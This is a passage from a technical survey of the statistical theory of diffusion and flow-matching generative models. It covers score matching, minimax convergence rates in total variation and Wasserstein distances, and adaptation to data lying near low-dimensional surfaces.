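where Z is standard Gaussian noise. For small t the noise has a size of about √(2t). By t = 5 less than 1% of the original signal remains, and X_t is close to pure noise. Some papers leave out the shrinking and use X_t = X_0 + √t·Z. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*, explain that the two versions differ only in the scale of the data and the speed of the clock.

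Let p_t be the density of X_t. The score, s(x, t) = ∇ log p_t(x), points in the direction in which this density rises fastest, and knowing it is enough to run the process backwards. The reverse process starts from X_T at a large time T. In each short step it moves the point x by (x + 2·s(x, t))·dt and adds fresh noise of variance 2·dt. The x term undoes the shrinking, and the score term moves the point towards regions where the noisy data are dense. At every time t the reversed points have distribution p_t, so at time 0 they have the data distribution. In practice, the model starts from a standard Gaussian instead of X_T and replaces s with a network ŝ.

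### Why training is regression

Nobody can observe the score of an unknown density. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, describe the way around this: the model regresses onto a random target whose conditional expectation is the score. The target comes from the noise that we added ourselves. If we know the starting point X_0, then X_t is Gaussian with centre m_t·X_0, and the score of that Gaussian is

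−(X_t − m_t·X_0)/σ_t² = −Z/σ_t.

Many starting points can lead to the same noisy point x. The density p_t(x) is an average of Gaussian densities over these starting points. Differentiating the average and dividing by p_t(x) shows that s(x, t) is the mean of −Z/σ_t given X_t = x. It follows that, for any function f,

E‖f(X_t, t) + Z/σ_t‖² = E‖f(X_t, t) − s(X_t, t)‖² + C_t,

where C_t does not depend on f. We can estimate the left side from data, and the first term on the right is the error we want to reduce. This is ordinary least-squares regression with X_t as the input and −Z/σ_t as a noisy label. The left side, averaged over t, is the denoising score matching loss. The name reflects the fact that a score estimate is also a guess at the clean data point, since

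s(x, t) = (m_t·E[X_0 | X_t = x] − x)/σ_t².

Clean pictures are limited but labels are not, because a computer can add new noise to the same picture any number of times. Oko and colleagues therefore treat the average over the noise as exact. They then show that n noisy copies in total, about one per picture, are enough if training draws the times with probability proportional to 1/t and reweights the loss to compensate. If training draws the times uniformly, their argument needs many more copies, because the labels near t = 0 are very large.

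If f can be any function, the loss on a finite sample is minimised by the score of the noised sample, and running the diffusion backwards with this score reproduces the training pictures. So De Bortoli's bound for a network that fits this empirical score almost perfectly is n^(-1/D) in W1, the same rate as for the raw sample. A better bound requires restricting the network, much as the discriminators of a GAN are restricted.

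### Learning the score with a network of limited size

Oko and colleagues assume that the data lie in the cube [−1, 1]^D and that the density there has smoothness β and stays between two positive constants. They measure smoothness on average over the cube, which allows some densities with jumps. However, the density must have derivatives of every order in a thin strip along the faces of the cube. The score network uses ReLU units, with a limit on the number of nonzero weights, and training must find the exact minimum of the loss. Sampling must stop at a small time t_0 instead of 0 because the labels −Z/σ_t grow so fast as t shrinks that the loss over the full time range would be infinite for every network.

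The proof begins by constructing a good network by hand. It approximates the density p_0 with N B-splines, which are bumps made of polynomial pieces. In D dimensions N bumps have a width of about N^(-1/D), so the approximation error is about N^(-β/D). Adding noise blurs the density, and blurring a sum of bumps gives the sum of the blurred bumps with the same coefficients. One set of N coefficients therefore describes p_t at every noise level. Each blurred bump is a product of D one-dimensional integrals, and a network whose size grows only like a power of log N can compute it from x and t. The gradient of p_t has a similar approximation, and dividing it by the approximation of p_t gives the score. The complete network has about N nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors, and its mean squared error at time t is at most of order

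N^(-2β/D)/σ_t².

The factor 1/σ_t² appears because differentiating a function blurred at width σ_t can magnify an error by 1/σ_t.

The score's formula has p_t in the denominator, so where p_t is small, a slight error in the density causes a large error in the score. The lower bound on the density prevents this inside the cube. But noise carries some mass across the faces, where p_t falls quickly towards zero, and the proof needs the additional smoothness in the strip to approximate the score accurately there.

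The strip has a width of about n^(-1/(2β+D)), so it shrinks as n grows, and Oko and colleagues note that it does not change the minimax rate. But the assumption is more restrictive at realistic sample sizes. For a million images of 32 by 32 pixels, with β = 2 and constants of 1, the width is 0.996. The strip covers everything except a central cube whose side is less than half a percent of the full side.

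The next step is to bound the cost of fitting the network to a finite sample. As in other regression problems, fitting about N weights to n data points adds an error of about N/n. The large labels near t = 0 do little harm here. Their squared size is about 1/t for small t, and the integral of 1/t from t_0 upwards is only logarithmic in 1/t_0. The factor 1/σ_t² in the approximation error also integrates to a logarithm. Summed over all times, the squared score error is therefore of order

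N^(-2β/D) + N/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The two terms are equal when N = n^(D/(2β+D)), which gives n^(-2β/(2β+D)).

The N bumps then have the same width as the best kernel in the classical problem. For the million images, N is about 982,000, which is also the number of Gaussians in Kwon and Chae's VAE. The squared error bound includes a logarithmic factor of (log n)^18, or about 3 × 10^20 for a million samples, so the bound shows how the error scales but is too loose to give a useful estimate of its size.

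### From score error to total variation

Girsanov's theorem converts an error in the score into an error in the distribution. It compares two random processes that receive the same kind of noise but drift differently. In a short step of length dt, the true and the estimated reverse processes both make a Gaussian jump with variance 2·dt per coordinate. The centres of the two jumps differ by 2·(s − ŝ)·dt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which is ‖s − ŝ‖²·dt. Adding up the steps gives

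KL(true paths ‖ estimated paths) = ∫ E‖s(X_t, t) − ŝ(X_t, t)‖² dt.

The endpoint of a path contains no more information than the whole path, so the divergence between the two endpoint distributions is no larger than the divergence between the two path distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence. For example, a total squared score error of 0.02 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. With the squared score error derived above, the total variation error is n^(-β/(2β+D)) up to logarithmic factors, which is the minimax rate.

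Two smaller errors remain. Stopping at t_0 leaves a little noise in the samples, which is negligible if t_0 is a sufficiently high negative power of n. Starting from a standard Gaussian instead of X_T adds an error of about e^(−T), so Oko and colleagues choose T = β·log n/(2β + D), just large enough to shrink this error to the size of the main one. A computer also has to use steps of finite length, but a number of steps polynomial in n is enough.

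For the million images, this choice of T shows that an optimal rate can be a very weak guarantee. With β = 2, T is about 0.009. By then the forward process has shrunk each picture by less than 1% and added noise of size 0.13, so the pictures are far from pure noise. Such a short process is enough for the theorem because the optimal rate corresponds to a total variation error of 0.991.

### Reaching the faster rate in W1

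Since the data are bounded, the total variation theorem gives a W1 error of n^(-β/(2β+D)), which is slower than the minimax rate of n^(-(β+1)/(2β+D)). The gap arises because Girsanov's theorem weights score errors equally at every noise level, while their effect on W1 depends on when they occur. From time t to the end of sampling, a point moves only about √t, so errors late in sampling misplace mass by only a short distance.

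Oko and colleagues make this precise by comparing a series of processes that switch from the true score to the estimated score at different times. They find that an interval ending at noise level t contributes at most about

√t · (squared score error accumulated in the interval)^(1/2)

to the W1 error, up to logarithmic factors.

The noise has width r = √t, and the best kernel width is h = n^(-1/(2β+D)). When r is below h, the density is still rough and the score is hard to learn, but the resulting error is only h·h^β = h^(β+1), which is the optimal rate. The error is larger at high noise levels, where a network with N weights still has an estimation error of N/n = h^(2β). When r is near 1, this contributes h^β to the W1 error.

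Such a large network is wasteful at high noise levels, because the noise has already removed all detail finer than r. About r^(-D) bumps are then enough, and the contribution to W1 falls to

r·√(r^(-D)/n) = r^(1−D/2)/√n.

The finest scale dominates when D is at least 3, as in the W1 calculation for kernel estimators, and the expression equals h^(β+1) at r = h.

Oko and colleagues therefore divide the time range into about log n intervals and give each its own network of a suitable size. Each interval after the first ends at no more than twice its starting time. The table shows the effect for a million samples with D = 10, β = 2 and constants set to 1.

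| Noise width r | Bumps needed | W1 contribution with a separate network | W1 contribution with one large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 19,000 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.53 | 600 | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The resulting rate is n^(-(β+1−δ)/(2β+D)) for any fixed δ > 0. The loss of δ arises because the construction uses slightly more than r^(-D) bumps. When the data lie on a linear subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces D.

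Practitioners usually train a single network for all noise levels. Oko and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may find simpler functions at high noise levels without an explicit constraint, and that common weightings of the loss favour accuracy at those levels. Both ideas are plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover them. For a single network, their analysis gives only the slower W1 rate.

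### Densities with gaps

A density that stays above a positive constant on a cube has no gaps, whereas photographs presumably leave most of the cube of possible pixel values almost empty. Zhang and colleagues add that assuming this lower bound hides the main advantage of diffusion models. Together with bounded support, the bound implies a log-Sobolev inequality, which roughly means that no bottlenecks separate the regions of high probability. Langevin dynamics, a simpler method that uses only the score of the clean data, is already statistically efficient for such distributions. Gradual noising should help most when the inequality fails, as it does for a distribution on two separate intervals.

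Zhang and colleagues drop both the lower bound and the bounded support. They require only that the data be sub-Gaussian, meaning that the tails in every direction fall at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. They estimate p_t and its gradient with kernel estimators instead of training a network, then divide the gradient by the density to get the score. Where the estimated density is below 1/(n·t^(D/2)), they set the score to zero.

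At this threshold a region of width √t contains about one sample point on average, so the data say almost nothing about the score there. Ignoring such places is cheap. The squared score is typically about 1/t, and because the tails are light, the total probability of these places is only about 1/(n·t^(D/2)). Elsewhere the kernel estimators have an error of the same order. For t below 1, the squared score error is therefore about

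1/(n·t^(D/2+1)),

up to logarithmic factors, for every sub-Gaussian distribution, with no smoothness assumption at all.

Integrating this from the stopping time t_0 upwards gives 1/(n·t_0^(D/2)), which grows without bound as t_0 approaches zero. If the density has smoothness β, stopping at t_0 blurs it by about t_0^(β/2), and t_0 = n^(-2/(2β+D)) best balances the two errors. The total variation error is then n^(-β/(2β+D)), the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors.

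In exchange, β can be at most 2, the user has to know β to choose t_0, and the result covers neither neural networks nor W1. Reversing the noising of the raw sample exactly and stopping at t_0 would give a Gaussian kernel estimator of width √t_0, which is the classical best width here. The first two restrictions apply to that estimator too, because its best width depends on β and it can't exploit more than two derivatives. The theorem thus shows that a diffusion model can match a kernel estimator on densities with gaps, but not that it can do better.

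Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, estimate the score of the clean data at t = 0, which is a harder target. They also do not require a positive lower bound on the density, but they assume that the density is positive everywhere, that its tails are sub-Gaussian and that its score is Lipschitz. The Lipschitz condition corresponds roughly to β = 2. Their estimator smooths the sample with a Gaussian kernel of variance v and divides the gradient of the smoothed density by the larger of the smoothed density and n^(-2).

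The analysis borrows from empirical Bayes, the statistical theory of removing noise from many observations without knowing the distribution of the clean values. A result from that field bounds the squared difference between two such regularised scores by the squared Hellinger distance between the two smoothed distributions, divided by v, up to logarithmic factors. The Hellinger term is about 1/(n·v^(D/2)), and smoothing adds a bias of order v. Balancing 1/(n·v^(D/2+1)) against v gives a squared score error of

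n^(-2/(D+4)).

Wibisono and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the score itself suffers from the curse of dimensionality whatever the estimator.

Their guarantee for the resulting diffusion model is much weaker. It requires on the order of ε^(-(D+4)) samples to reach a total variation error of ε, which is the square of the minimax number for β = 2. For D = 10 and ε = 0.1, with constants of 1, that is 10^14 samples instead of 10^7. The guarantee is weaker because it relies on a general theorem about sampling, which requires very short steps and the same score accuracy at every noise level. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the permitted score error vary with t.

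### Sampling all the way to time zero

Dou, Kotekal and colleagues (2024), in *From optimal score matching to optimal sampling*, call early stopping "quite ad hoc and unprincipled". They remark that a cynic could accuse Zhang and colleagues of choosing t_0 purely to obtain the desired rate. Their method needs no early stopping or additional smoothness at the boundary, and its error bound in total variation has no logarithmic factors. It still assumes bounded support and a positive lower bound on the density.

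Their main theorem gives the exact minimax rate for estimating the score at each noise level, in one dimension. With h = n^(-1/(2β+1)) and β of at least 1, the squared error is of order

- h^(2β−2) when t is below h²,
- 1/(n·t^(3/2)) when t is between h² and 1,
- 1/(n·t²) when t is above 1.

The bound of Oko and colleagues, h^(2β)/t, agrees with the exact rate at t = h² but is too large on either side. As t falls below h², the bound grows without limit, while the exact rate levels off because a density with at least one derivative has a score that we can estimate directly. Integrating the bound over t also produces a logarithm, because of the factor 1/t. The exact rates avoid this logarithm, since the first range of t contributes h²·h^(2β−2) = h^(2β), the middle range contributes 1/(n·h), which is also h^(2β), and the last contributes only 1/n. By Girsanov's theorem, the total variation error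 is then h^β.

For β below 1 the density need not have a derivative, so its score may not exist at t = 0. When t is below h², the best squared error is t^(β−1), which grows as t shrinks. The score of a noised uniform distribution achieves this error without using the data. The integral of t^(β−1) from 0 to h² is of order h^(2β), so using this estimate does not worsen the final rate.

Dou and colleagues show that the jump in the density at the edge of its support does not slow estimation of the score either. The jump makes the gradient of p_t hard to estimate there, but the score is this gradient divided by p_t, and the ratio is easier to estimate. At least in one dimension, the strip of infinite smoothness in the theorem of Oko and colleagues is therefore required by their method rather than by the problem itself.

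In D dimensions, Dou and colleagues state a total variation rate of n^(-β/(2β+D)) and, for β of at least 1 and D above 2, a W1 rate of n^(-(β+1)/(2β+D)). They construct a new estimator for each noise level, so they need no separate networks. At low noise levels they fit a kernel estimator to the clean data, blur it and compute its score. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, theirs can take negative values, so the result is not limited to β of at most 2. Once such a density estimate is available, the reverse process is mainly a way to sample from it. The result shows that using the diffusion framework causes no statistical loss, but it leaves open whether a trained network does as well.

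Another way to handle the boundary is to reflect the noisy points whenever they reach the edge of a bounded region, so that they stay inside it. Implementations often clip values that go too far out of range, which the usual theory ignores. Strauch and Trottner describe joint work with Holk on these reflected diffusion models in a summary in the report by Christensen and colleagues. For smooth densities with a positive lower bound, neural networks again reach the minimax rate in total variation up to small logarithmic factors. The proof is harder because the noised distribution no longer has an explicit formula.

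### Flow matching

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion models, generates data without adding noise during sampling. Training again uses points of the form X_t = m_t·X_0 + σ_t·Z, where t = 0 is the data and t = 1 is pure noise. As t changes, each pair (X_0, Z) traces a path with a known velocity. Several paths can cross the same point at different velocities, and the network learns the average velocity by least squares. Moving points along this average velocity field gives the correct distribution at every time, because the mass flowing through a small region depends only on the average velocity there. To generate a sample, one draws Z and solves an ordinary differential equation from t = 1 back towards 0.

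Fukumizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Flow matching achieves almost minimax optimal convergence*, adapt the analysis of Oko and colleagues to this setting. If the noise size σ_t shrinks like t^κ near the data, with κ of at least 1/2, their error bound is

n^(-(β + 1/(2κ) − δ)/(2β+D))

for any fixed δ > 0. It holds in W1 and also in the stricter W2, for which Oko and colleagues have no result. With κ = 1/2, the usual choice in diffusion models, the rate is almost optimal.

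The popular straight path, X_t = (1 − t)·X_0 + t·Z, has κ = 1 and a slower bound, with β + 1/2 in place of β + 1. For D = 10, β = 2 and constants of 1, this bound requires about 400,000 samples to guarantee an error of 0.1, instead of 46,000. The slower rate is only an upper bound, and the difference between the two rates probably comes from the proof. Fukumizu and colleagues use the same upper bound on the training loss for every time interval, although on the straight path the loss accumulated over an interval of length t is only of order t, up to logarithms. Including that factor of t would seem to give the faster rate for every κ.

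Flow matching avoids randomness during sampling, so its analysis cannot use Girsanov's theorem. The theorem relies on overlap between random steps, but the paths produced by two slightly different velocity fields need not overlap at all. Fukumizu and colleagues know of no way to turn velocity errors into a total variation bound, so they track how far apart two solutions of the differential equation can drift. This requires a new assumption that the best guess at the clean data point moves at most a constant times as far as the noisy point does. They also keep the lower bound on the density, additional smoothness near the boundary (more than 11 derivatives when β = 2), early stopping and a separate network for each time interval.

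Oko and colleagues need early stopping to keep the training loss finite. Fukumizu and colleagues give a different reason for it. If the network fitted the sample's velocity field perfectly, the path ended with a small amount of noise and sampling ran all the way to that end, the output distribution would be a Gaussian kernel density estimator, which cannot benefit from more than two derivatives of smoothness. Kunkel and Trabs have since analysed flow matching using kernel density estimation. Christensen and colleagues report convergence rates in W1 without early stopping.

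## Diffusion and flow models when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface

If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, diffusion models can reach a W1 error of n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate, which Divol's kernel estimator and the Wasserstein GAN of Stéphanovitch and colleagues also attain. Training requires neither prior knowledge of the surface nor a separate step to find it. The score reflects the surface's shape, and at low noise it is nearly a function of d variables.

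### The score near a surface

Suppose we add Gaussian noise of size σ to a clean point X_0 on the surface, without shrinking it. As the previous section showed, the score at a noisy point x depends on E[X_0 | x], the average clean point that could have produced it:

s(x) = (E[X_0 | x] − x)/σ².

A clean point y enters this average with a weight proportional to q(y)·exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where q is the density on the surface. Let π(x) be the point of the surface nearest to x, and let v = x − π(x), which is perpendicular to the surface. Expanding the square gives

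‖x − y‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖π(x) − y‖² + 2·v·(π(x) − y).

The term ‖v‖² is the same for every y, so it cancels when we normalise the weights. On a flat surface the cross term 2·v·(π(x) − y) is zero, because v is perpendicular to the surface. The average then depends on x only through π(x), which has d coordinates. At low noise, only clean points close to π(x) get much weight.

On a curved surface with reach τ, the cross term remains, but it is at most ‖v‖/τ times ‖π(x) − y‖². It therefore acts like a small change in the noise level as long as ‖v‖ is well below τ. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) find such an interaction between noise and curvature in their formula for the score at low noise in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*.

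Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expand the log density of the noisy data for small σ:

log p_σ(x) = −‖v‖²/(2σ²) + log q(π(x)) + H(x) + constant,

up to an error that vanishes with σ. H depends on the curvature of the surface but not on σ. Taking the gradient splits the score into a pull of −v/σ² towards the surface and a remainder of moderate size that carries the density. For a 32 by 32 colour image with d = 10 and σ = 0.01, the noise moves a point about 0.55 away from the surface. The pull is then about 5,500, while the density contributes about 1 if log q has a slope of 1.

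At high noise, a point may be about equally close to several parts of the surface, so the nearest surface point is no longer a useful summary. But the noise has erased detail finer than σ, so about σ^(-d) patches of the surface are enough to describe the score. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of local components that together move the point towards the surface. Fu and colleagues also count patches on the surface at high noise, and work with the nearest point at low noise. Neither calculation needs a grid in D dimensions.

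### Flat subspaces

The simplest surface is a linear subspace. Let X_0 = AZ, where Z has d coordinates and A is a D × d matrix with orthonormal columns. The score then splits exactly, at every noise level:

s(x) = A·s_Z(Aᵀx) − (x − AAᵀx)/σ².

Here s_Z is the score of the noisy version of Z. The network has to learn the matrix A, which describes the subspace, and a function of d variables. Oko and colleagues use this structure to replace D with d in their W1 rate. They assume that Z has a density on a cube, with the same lower bound and the same extra smoothness near the faces as in their full-dimensional theorem.

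Chen, Huang, Zhao and Wang analysed linear subspaces in 2023 under weaker conditions. They require light tails and a Lipschitz score within the subspace, but no lower bound on the density. Fu and colleagues give the resulting total variation bound as D·n^(-(1−δ)/(d+5)) for small δ. This bound can only apply to the distribution within the subspace, because any tilt of the estimated subspace would make the total variation distance in the full space equal to 1. If d = 10, constants are 1 and the factor D is ignored, an error of 0.1 requires about 10^15 samples, compared with 10^7 at the minimax rate for β = 2, which corresponds roughly to a Lipschitz score.

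### Curved surfaces

The score has no such exact decomposition on a curved surface. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2024) describes the errors in the surface and in the distribution as coupled in a complicated way.

Tang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptivity of Diffusion Models to Manifold Structures*, nevertheless prove that a diffusion model reaches the minimax W1 rate. They make essentially the same assumptions as in their earlier minimax theorem. Here s is again the number of bounded derivatives of the surface, and β is at most s − 1.

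The proof follows that of Oko and colleagues, with a separate network for each time interval. Let h = n^(-1/(2β+d)), the best kernel width on the surface. For times t below h², the noise is narrower than h, and the network describes the surface with about h^(-d) polynomial patches of width h. The resulting error has two parts:

- A patch misses the surface by about h^s. Since the pull towards the surface has a factor of about 1/t, this makes the score wrong by about h^s/t. Squaring this and integrating over a time interval of length t gives h^(2s)/t.
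- Approximating the density on the patches adds about h^(2β) to the integrated squared error.

To convert the total into a W1 error, we multiply by t and take the square root, as Oko and colleagues do. This gives

h^s + √t·h^β,

and since t is at most h², the total is at most h^s + h^(β+1). The surface has at least β + 1 derivatives, so h^s is never the larger term, and the error is h^(β+1) = n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)). At higher noise levels, smaller networks keep the error at or below this size, as in the full-dimensional case.

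Sampling stops at a time of about h^(2s), which leaves noise of size h^s in each coordinate. At that time the integrated squared score error, h^(2s)/t, is of order 1, so Girsanov's theorem gives no useful bound on the total variation distance. No other proof could give one either, because no estimator is consistent in total variation when the surface is unknown.

Tang and Yang also consider metrics between total variation and W1, whose test functions change by at most ‖x − y‖^γ between x and y, with γ between 0 and 1. The surface then contributes an error of h^(γs) = n^(-γs/(2β+d)), while the best possible estimator of the surface achieves n^(-γs/d). With β = 2, s = 3, d = 10, γ = 1/2 and constants of 1, their bound requires about 2 billion samples for an error of 0.1, compared with 5 million at the minimax rate.

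They suspect that the loss is real and comes from adding noise equally in all directions, which may hide fine detail of the surface. Another possible explanation is the size of the patches. An estimator that only has to find the surface can use patches as narrow as the gaps between data points, about n^(-1/d), but the network's patches have a larger width, h. Narrower patches would require more parameters, which would increase the error in the density. It is unclear whether a better-designed network could use one width to find the surface and another to estimate the density.

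The same paper shows why diffusion models use many noise levels. Tang and Yang also analyze Langevin dynamics run with the score at a single noise level σ. This leaves noise of that size in the output, so σ has to be small, but a small σ makes the score nearly singular and hard to learn. For β up to 4, their best choice of σ gives a W1 error of n^(-1/(d+8)). With d = 10, reaching an error of 0.1 requires 10^18 samples, compared with 46,000 for the diffusion model with β = 2. The Langevin result also requires a good starting distribution and a Poincaré inequality, which excludes data in several separate clusters.

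The network sizes in the diffusion theorem depend on d, β and s, and Tang and Yang leave a method for choosing these sizes from the data to future work. They also ignore the error from sampling in discrete steps.

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation* extends the analysis to generators that take an input, with inputs and outputs each lying on their own surface. The bound adapts to both intrinsic dimensions. It reduces to the minimax W1 rate when there is no input and the surface is sufficiently smooth, and to the classical regression rate, with the intrinsic dimension of the input, when the task is to predict an average output.

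### The cost of a large ambient dimension

The constant in Tang and Yang's rate grows with D, even though the exponent does not depend on D, and later papers disagree about how fast the constant grows. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Deligiannidis and Rousseau, 2024) gives it as D^(β+d/2), while Fu and colleagues give it as e^D. For D = 3,072, d = 10 and β = 2, these factors are about 10^24 and 10^1334. Even the smaller one would multiply the number of samples required for a given error by about 10^114. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also describe the dependence as exponential, and add that the rate then becomes ineffective once D is of order log n. Wu and Maggioni raised the same concern about constants.

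The constant need not be that large. The random noise v in the cross term 2·v·(π(x) − y) has length about σ√D, but its component in any fixed direction is only about σ, whatever the value of D. The surface near π(x) extends in only about d directions, so the largest component that affects the cross term is of order σ√d, up to logarithmic factors. Azangulov and colleagues make such an argument precise using the theory of the extremes of Gaussian processes, and their rate for learning the score does not depend on D.

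Fu and colleagues list the resulting W1 bound as √D·n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)+δ), where δ can be any small positive number. The factor √D cancels if we measure the error relative to the diagonal of the pixel cube, which has length √D. In absolute terms, it raises the sample size needed for an error of 0.1 from 46,000 to about 6 × 10^12. Unlike an ordinary diffusion model, the estimator first fits local low-dimensional models of the surface to the data and then builds the score network from them.

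Two papers from 2026 instead construct a score network in the original coordinates and remove δ from the exponent. At low noise, such a network has to compute π(x), the point on the surface nearest to x. If it approximated π as an arbitrary smooth function of D variables, its size would again be subject to the curse of dimensionality. Fu and colleagues avoid this by placing a finite set of anchor points on the surface. The network starts from an anchor near x and refines its estimate of π(x) in only d coordinates, using a few steps of Gauss–Newton, a standard method for least-squares problems.

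The bound from Fu and colleagues grows polynomially with D, but the degree is of order d. If the degree were exactly d, the factor for our 32 by 32 images with d = 10 would be about 10^35. The bound also includes powers of the surface's geometric constants and of one over the lowest density. They check that the geometric constants grow at most polynomially with D for some families of surfaces, such as spheres and flat tori, but nobody has checked this for photographs. Their theorem requires d above 2 and n large enough relative to D.

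Zhang, Huang and colleagues obtain the same exponent and focus on how the constants depend on curvature. Their network needs about ε^(-d/β) nonzero weights for an approximation error of ε, and the power of D in its size depends on d and the reach. A smaller reach requires a larger network, partly because the surface needs more local coordinate systems. If each patch's width is proportional to the reach, halving the reach multiplies the number of patches needed to cover a given area by 2^d, or about 1,000 for d = 10. The researchers motivate the analysis by observing that image generators often get the overall scene right but distort fingers. Strong curvature may be part of the reason, but an upper bound on the error can't establish that.

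### Noise around the surface

Real images contain noise and don't lie exactly on a surface. Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025) therefore model each data point as

X = g\*(U) + Gaussian noise,

where U is uniform on the d-dimensional cube and g\* is a smooth map into D dimensions. The map may fold or cross itself, and the distribution of g\*(U) may have regions of very low density. In this model β counts the bounded derivatives of g\*, which has one more than the density in the earlier results.

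The average clean point is now a ratio of two integrals over the d-dimensional cube:

∫ g\*(u)·w(x, u) du / ∫ w(x, u) du, with w(x, u) = exp(−‖x − g\*(u)‖²/(2σ²)).

In this formula, σ² includes the noise in the data and the noise that the model adds. Since the integrals run over d variables, a network can approximate them with a number of pieces that grows exponentially with d but not with D, even where no unique nearest point exists.

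Fu and colleagues give Yakovlev and Puchkin's total variation bound as n^(-β/(6β+2d)) times a power of D. With β = 3, d = 10 and constants of 1, an error of 0.1 requires about 5 × 10^12 samples even without the factor in D. The exponent of D is 6 plus the number of monomials of degree at most β in d variables. In this example the exponent is 292, so the factor is about 10^1018 when D = 3,072. The factor is polynomial in D for fixed β and d, so the result formally avoids the curse, but it gives no usable guarantee for images.

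Yakovlev uses the same model to study generators that produce a sample in a single step. A flow-matching model normally follows its velocity field through many small steps. The flow map instead takes a noise point directly to the place where the path starting there would be at time t. Yakovlev writes a candidate map as

Ψ_t(x) = x + t·v_t(x),

where v_t(x) is the average velocity along the path up to time t. The network learns both this average and the instantaneous velocity. Training minimises the usual flow-matching loss plus a penalty on any difference between the rate at which Ψ_t(x) changes with t and the learned instantaneous velocity at the point Ψ_t(x). The penalty is zero for the true flow map. This method is called self-distillation, because the model's own velocity field supervises its one-step map.

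The bound for the estimated flow map is n^(-2β/(5β+2d)), up to logarithmic factors. Yakovlev also deduces a W2 guarantee for the generated distribution that avoids the curse of dimensionality.

The theorem requires the Gaussian noise in the data to stay above a fixed positive level. This keeps the velocity field from becoming arbitrarily steep near the data, which could make small errors early on a path grow very large. It also makes early stopping unnecessary for straight paths. However, the requirement excludes data lying exactly on a surface, the case that Tang and Yang treat. The constant presumably grows as the permitted noise level shrinks.

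### Data without a smooth surface

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, for any distribution with enough finite moments, a suitable diffusion model has a Wasserstein-p error of about n^(-1/d\*). The Wasserstein-p distance generalises W1 and W2 to other powers of the distance moved, and d\* is their version of the Wasserstein dimension. The guarantee accounts for discrete sampling steps and the finite number of random noise draws in training.

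They describe their bound as the sharpest known for diffusion models, and as sharper in W1 than the bounds for surfaces by Oko and colleagues and by Tang and Yang. This is not correct for smooth densities, because (β+1)/(2β+d) is larger than 1/d when d is above 2 and β is positive, which makes the rate for smooth densities faster. Their bound is more general, and its rate is minimax when the support is regular and no smoothness is assumed, but the empirical distribution of the sample also attains that rate.

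Later in 2026, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, in *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, obtained a similar result for flow matching. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the Wasserstein-p error is at most of order

n^(-1/d) + (log(1/ξ)/n)^(1/(2p))

for every d above the Wasserstein dimension. The bound holds for a single training run with high probability, whereas the other rates in this section concern averages over training sets. The extra certainty costs little in W1. With a million samples and ξ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for the first when d = 10.

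The proof adds noise during sampling and compares random processes instead of deterministic paths, so it doesn't need Fukumizu and colleagues' assumption about how fast nearby paths separate. Adding noise requires no second network, because the velocity at a point is a known combination of the point and the score. Some practitioners sample this way and report better results, but the theorem doesn't cover the deterministic sampler that people usually associate with flow matching.

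The table lists the exponents, omitting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on D. The parameter β is the smoothness of the density, except in the rows marked †, where it is the smoothness of the map g\*. "Smooth surface" means a compact surface without boundary, with positive reach and a density bounded below by a positive constant.

| Result | Data | Error measure | Rate | Matched by a lower bound? |
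|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oko and colleagues | Flat subspace, density bounded below | W1 | n^(-(β+1−δ)/(2β+d)) | Yes, up to δ |
| Chen, Huang, Zhao and Wang | Flat subspace, light tails, Lipschitz score | Total variation within the subspace | n^(-(1−δ)/(d+5)) | No |
| Tang and Yang | Smooth surface | W1 | n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)) | Yes |
| Azangulov and colleagues | Smooth surface | W1 | n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)+δ) | Yes, up to δ |
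| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Smooth surface | Wasserstein | n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)) | Yes, in W1 |
| Fu and colleagues | Smooth surface, d above 2 | W1 | n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)) | Yes |
| Yakovlev and Puchkin † | Smooth image of a cube, plus noise | Total variation | n^(-β/(6β+2d)) | No |
| Yakovlev (one step) † | The same, with noise above a positive level | Flow-map error | n^(-2β/(5β+2d)) | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (diffusion) | Finite moments only | Wasserstein-p | n^(-1/d\*) | Yes, for regular supports without smoothness |
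| Chakraborty and colleagues (flow matching) | General, no density required | Wasserstein-p | n^(-1/d), for d above the Wasserstein dimension | Nearly, for regular supports and p below half their dimension |

### Reaching the surface with a poor score

A diffusion model can end up on the surface even if its score is badly wrong. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (Alieva, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the error in the score is at most a fixed fraction of the true score's length, at every point and every noise level. If this fraction is below 50%, the standard reverse process in continuous time approaches the surface with probability 1. With time t remaining, its distance from the surface is at most of order √(t·log(1/t)).

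The result for discrete steps follows from a simple calculation near the surface. With time t remaining, the reverse process moves a point towards the nearest surface point at a speed of about ‖v‖/t, where ‖v‖ is the distance between them. A step of length t/2 therefore removes half of the distance, and still removes at least a quarter if the score has a relative error of 50%. Each step also adds fresh noise, but its variance halves from one step to the next. The distance to the surface therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, even though each step takes up half of the remaining time.

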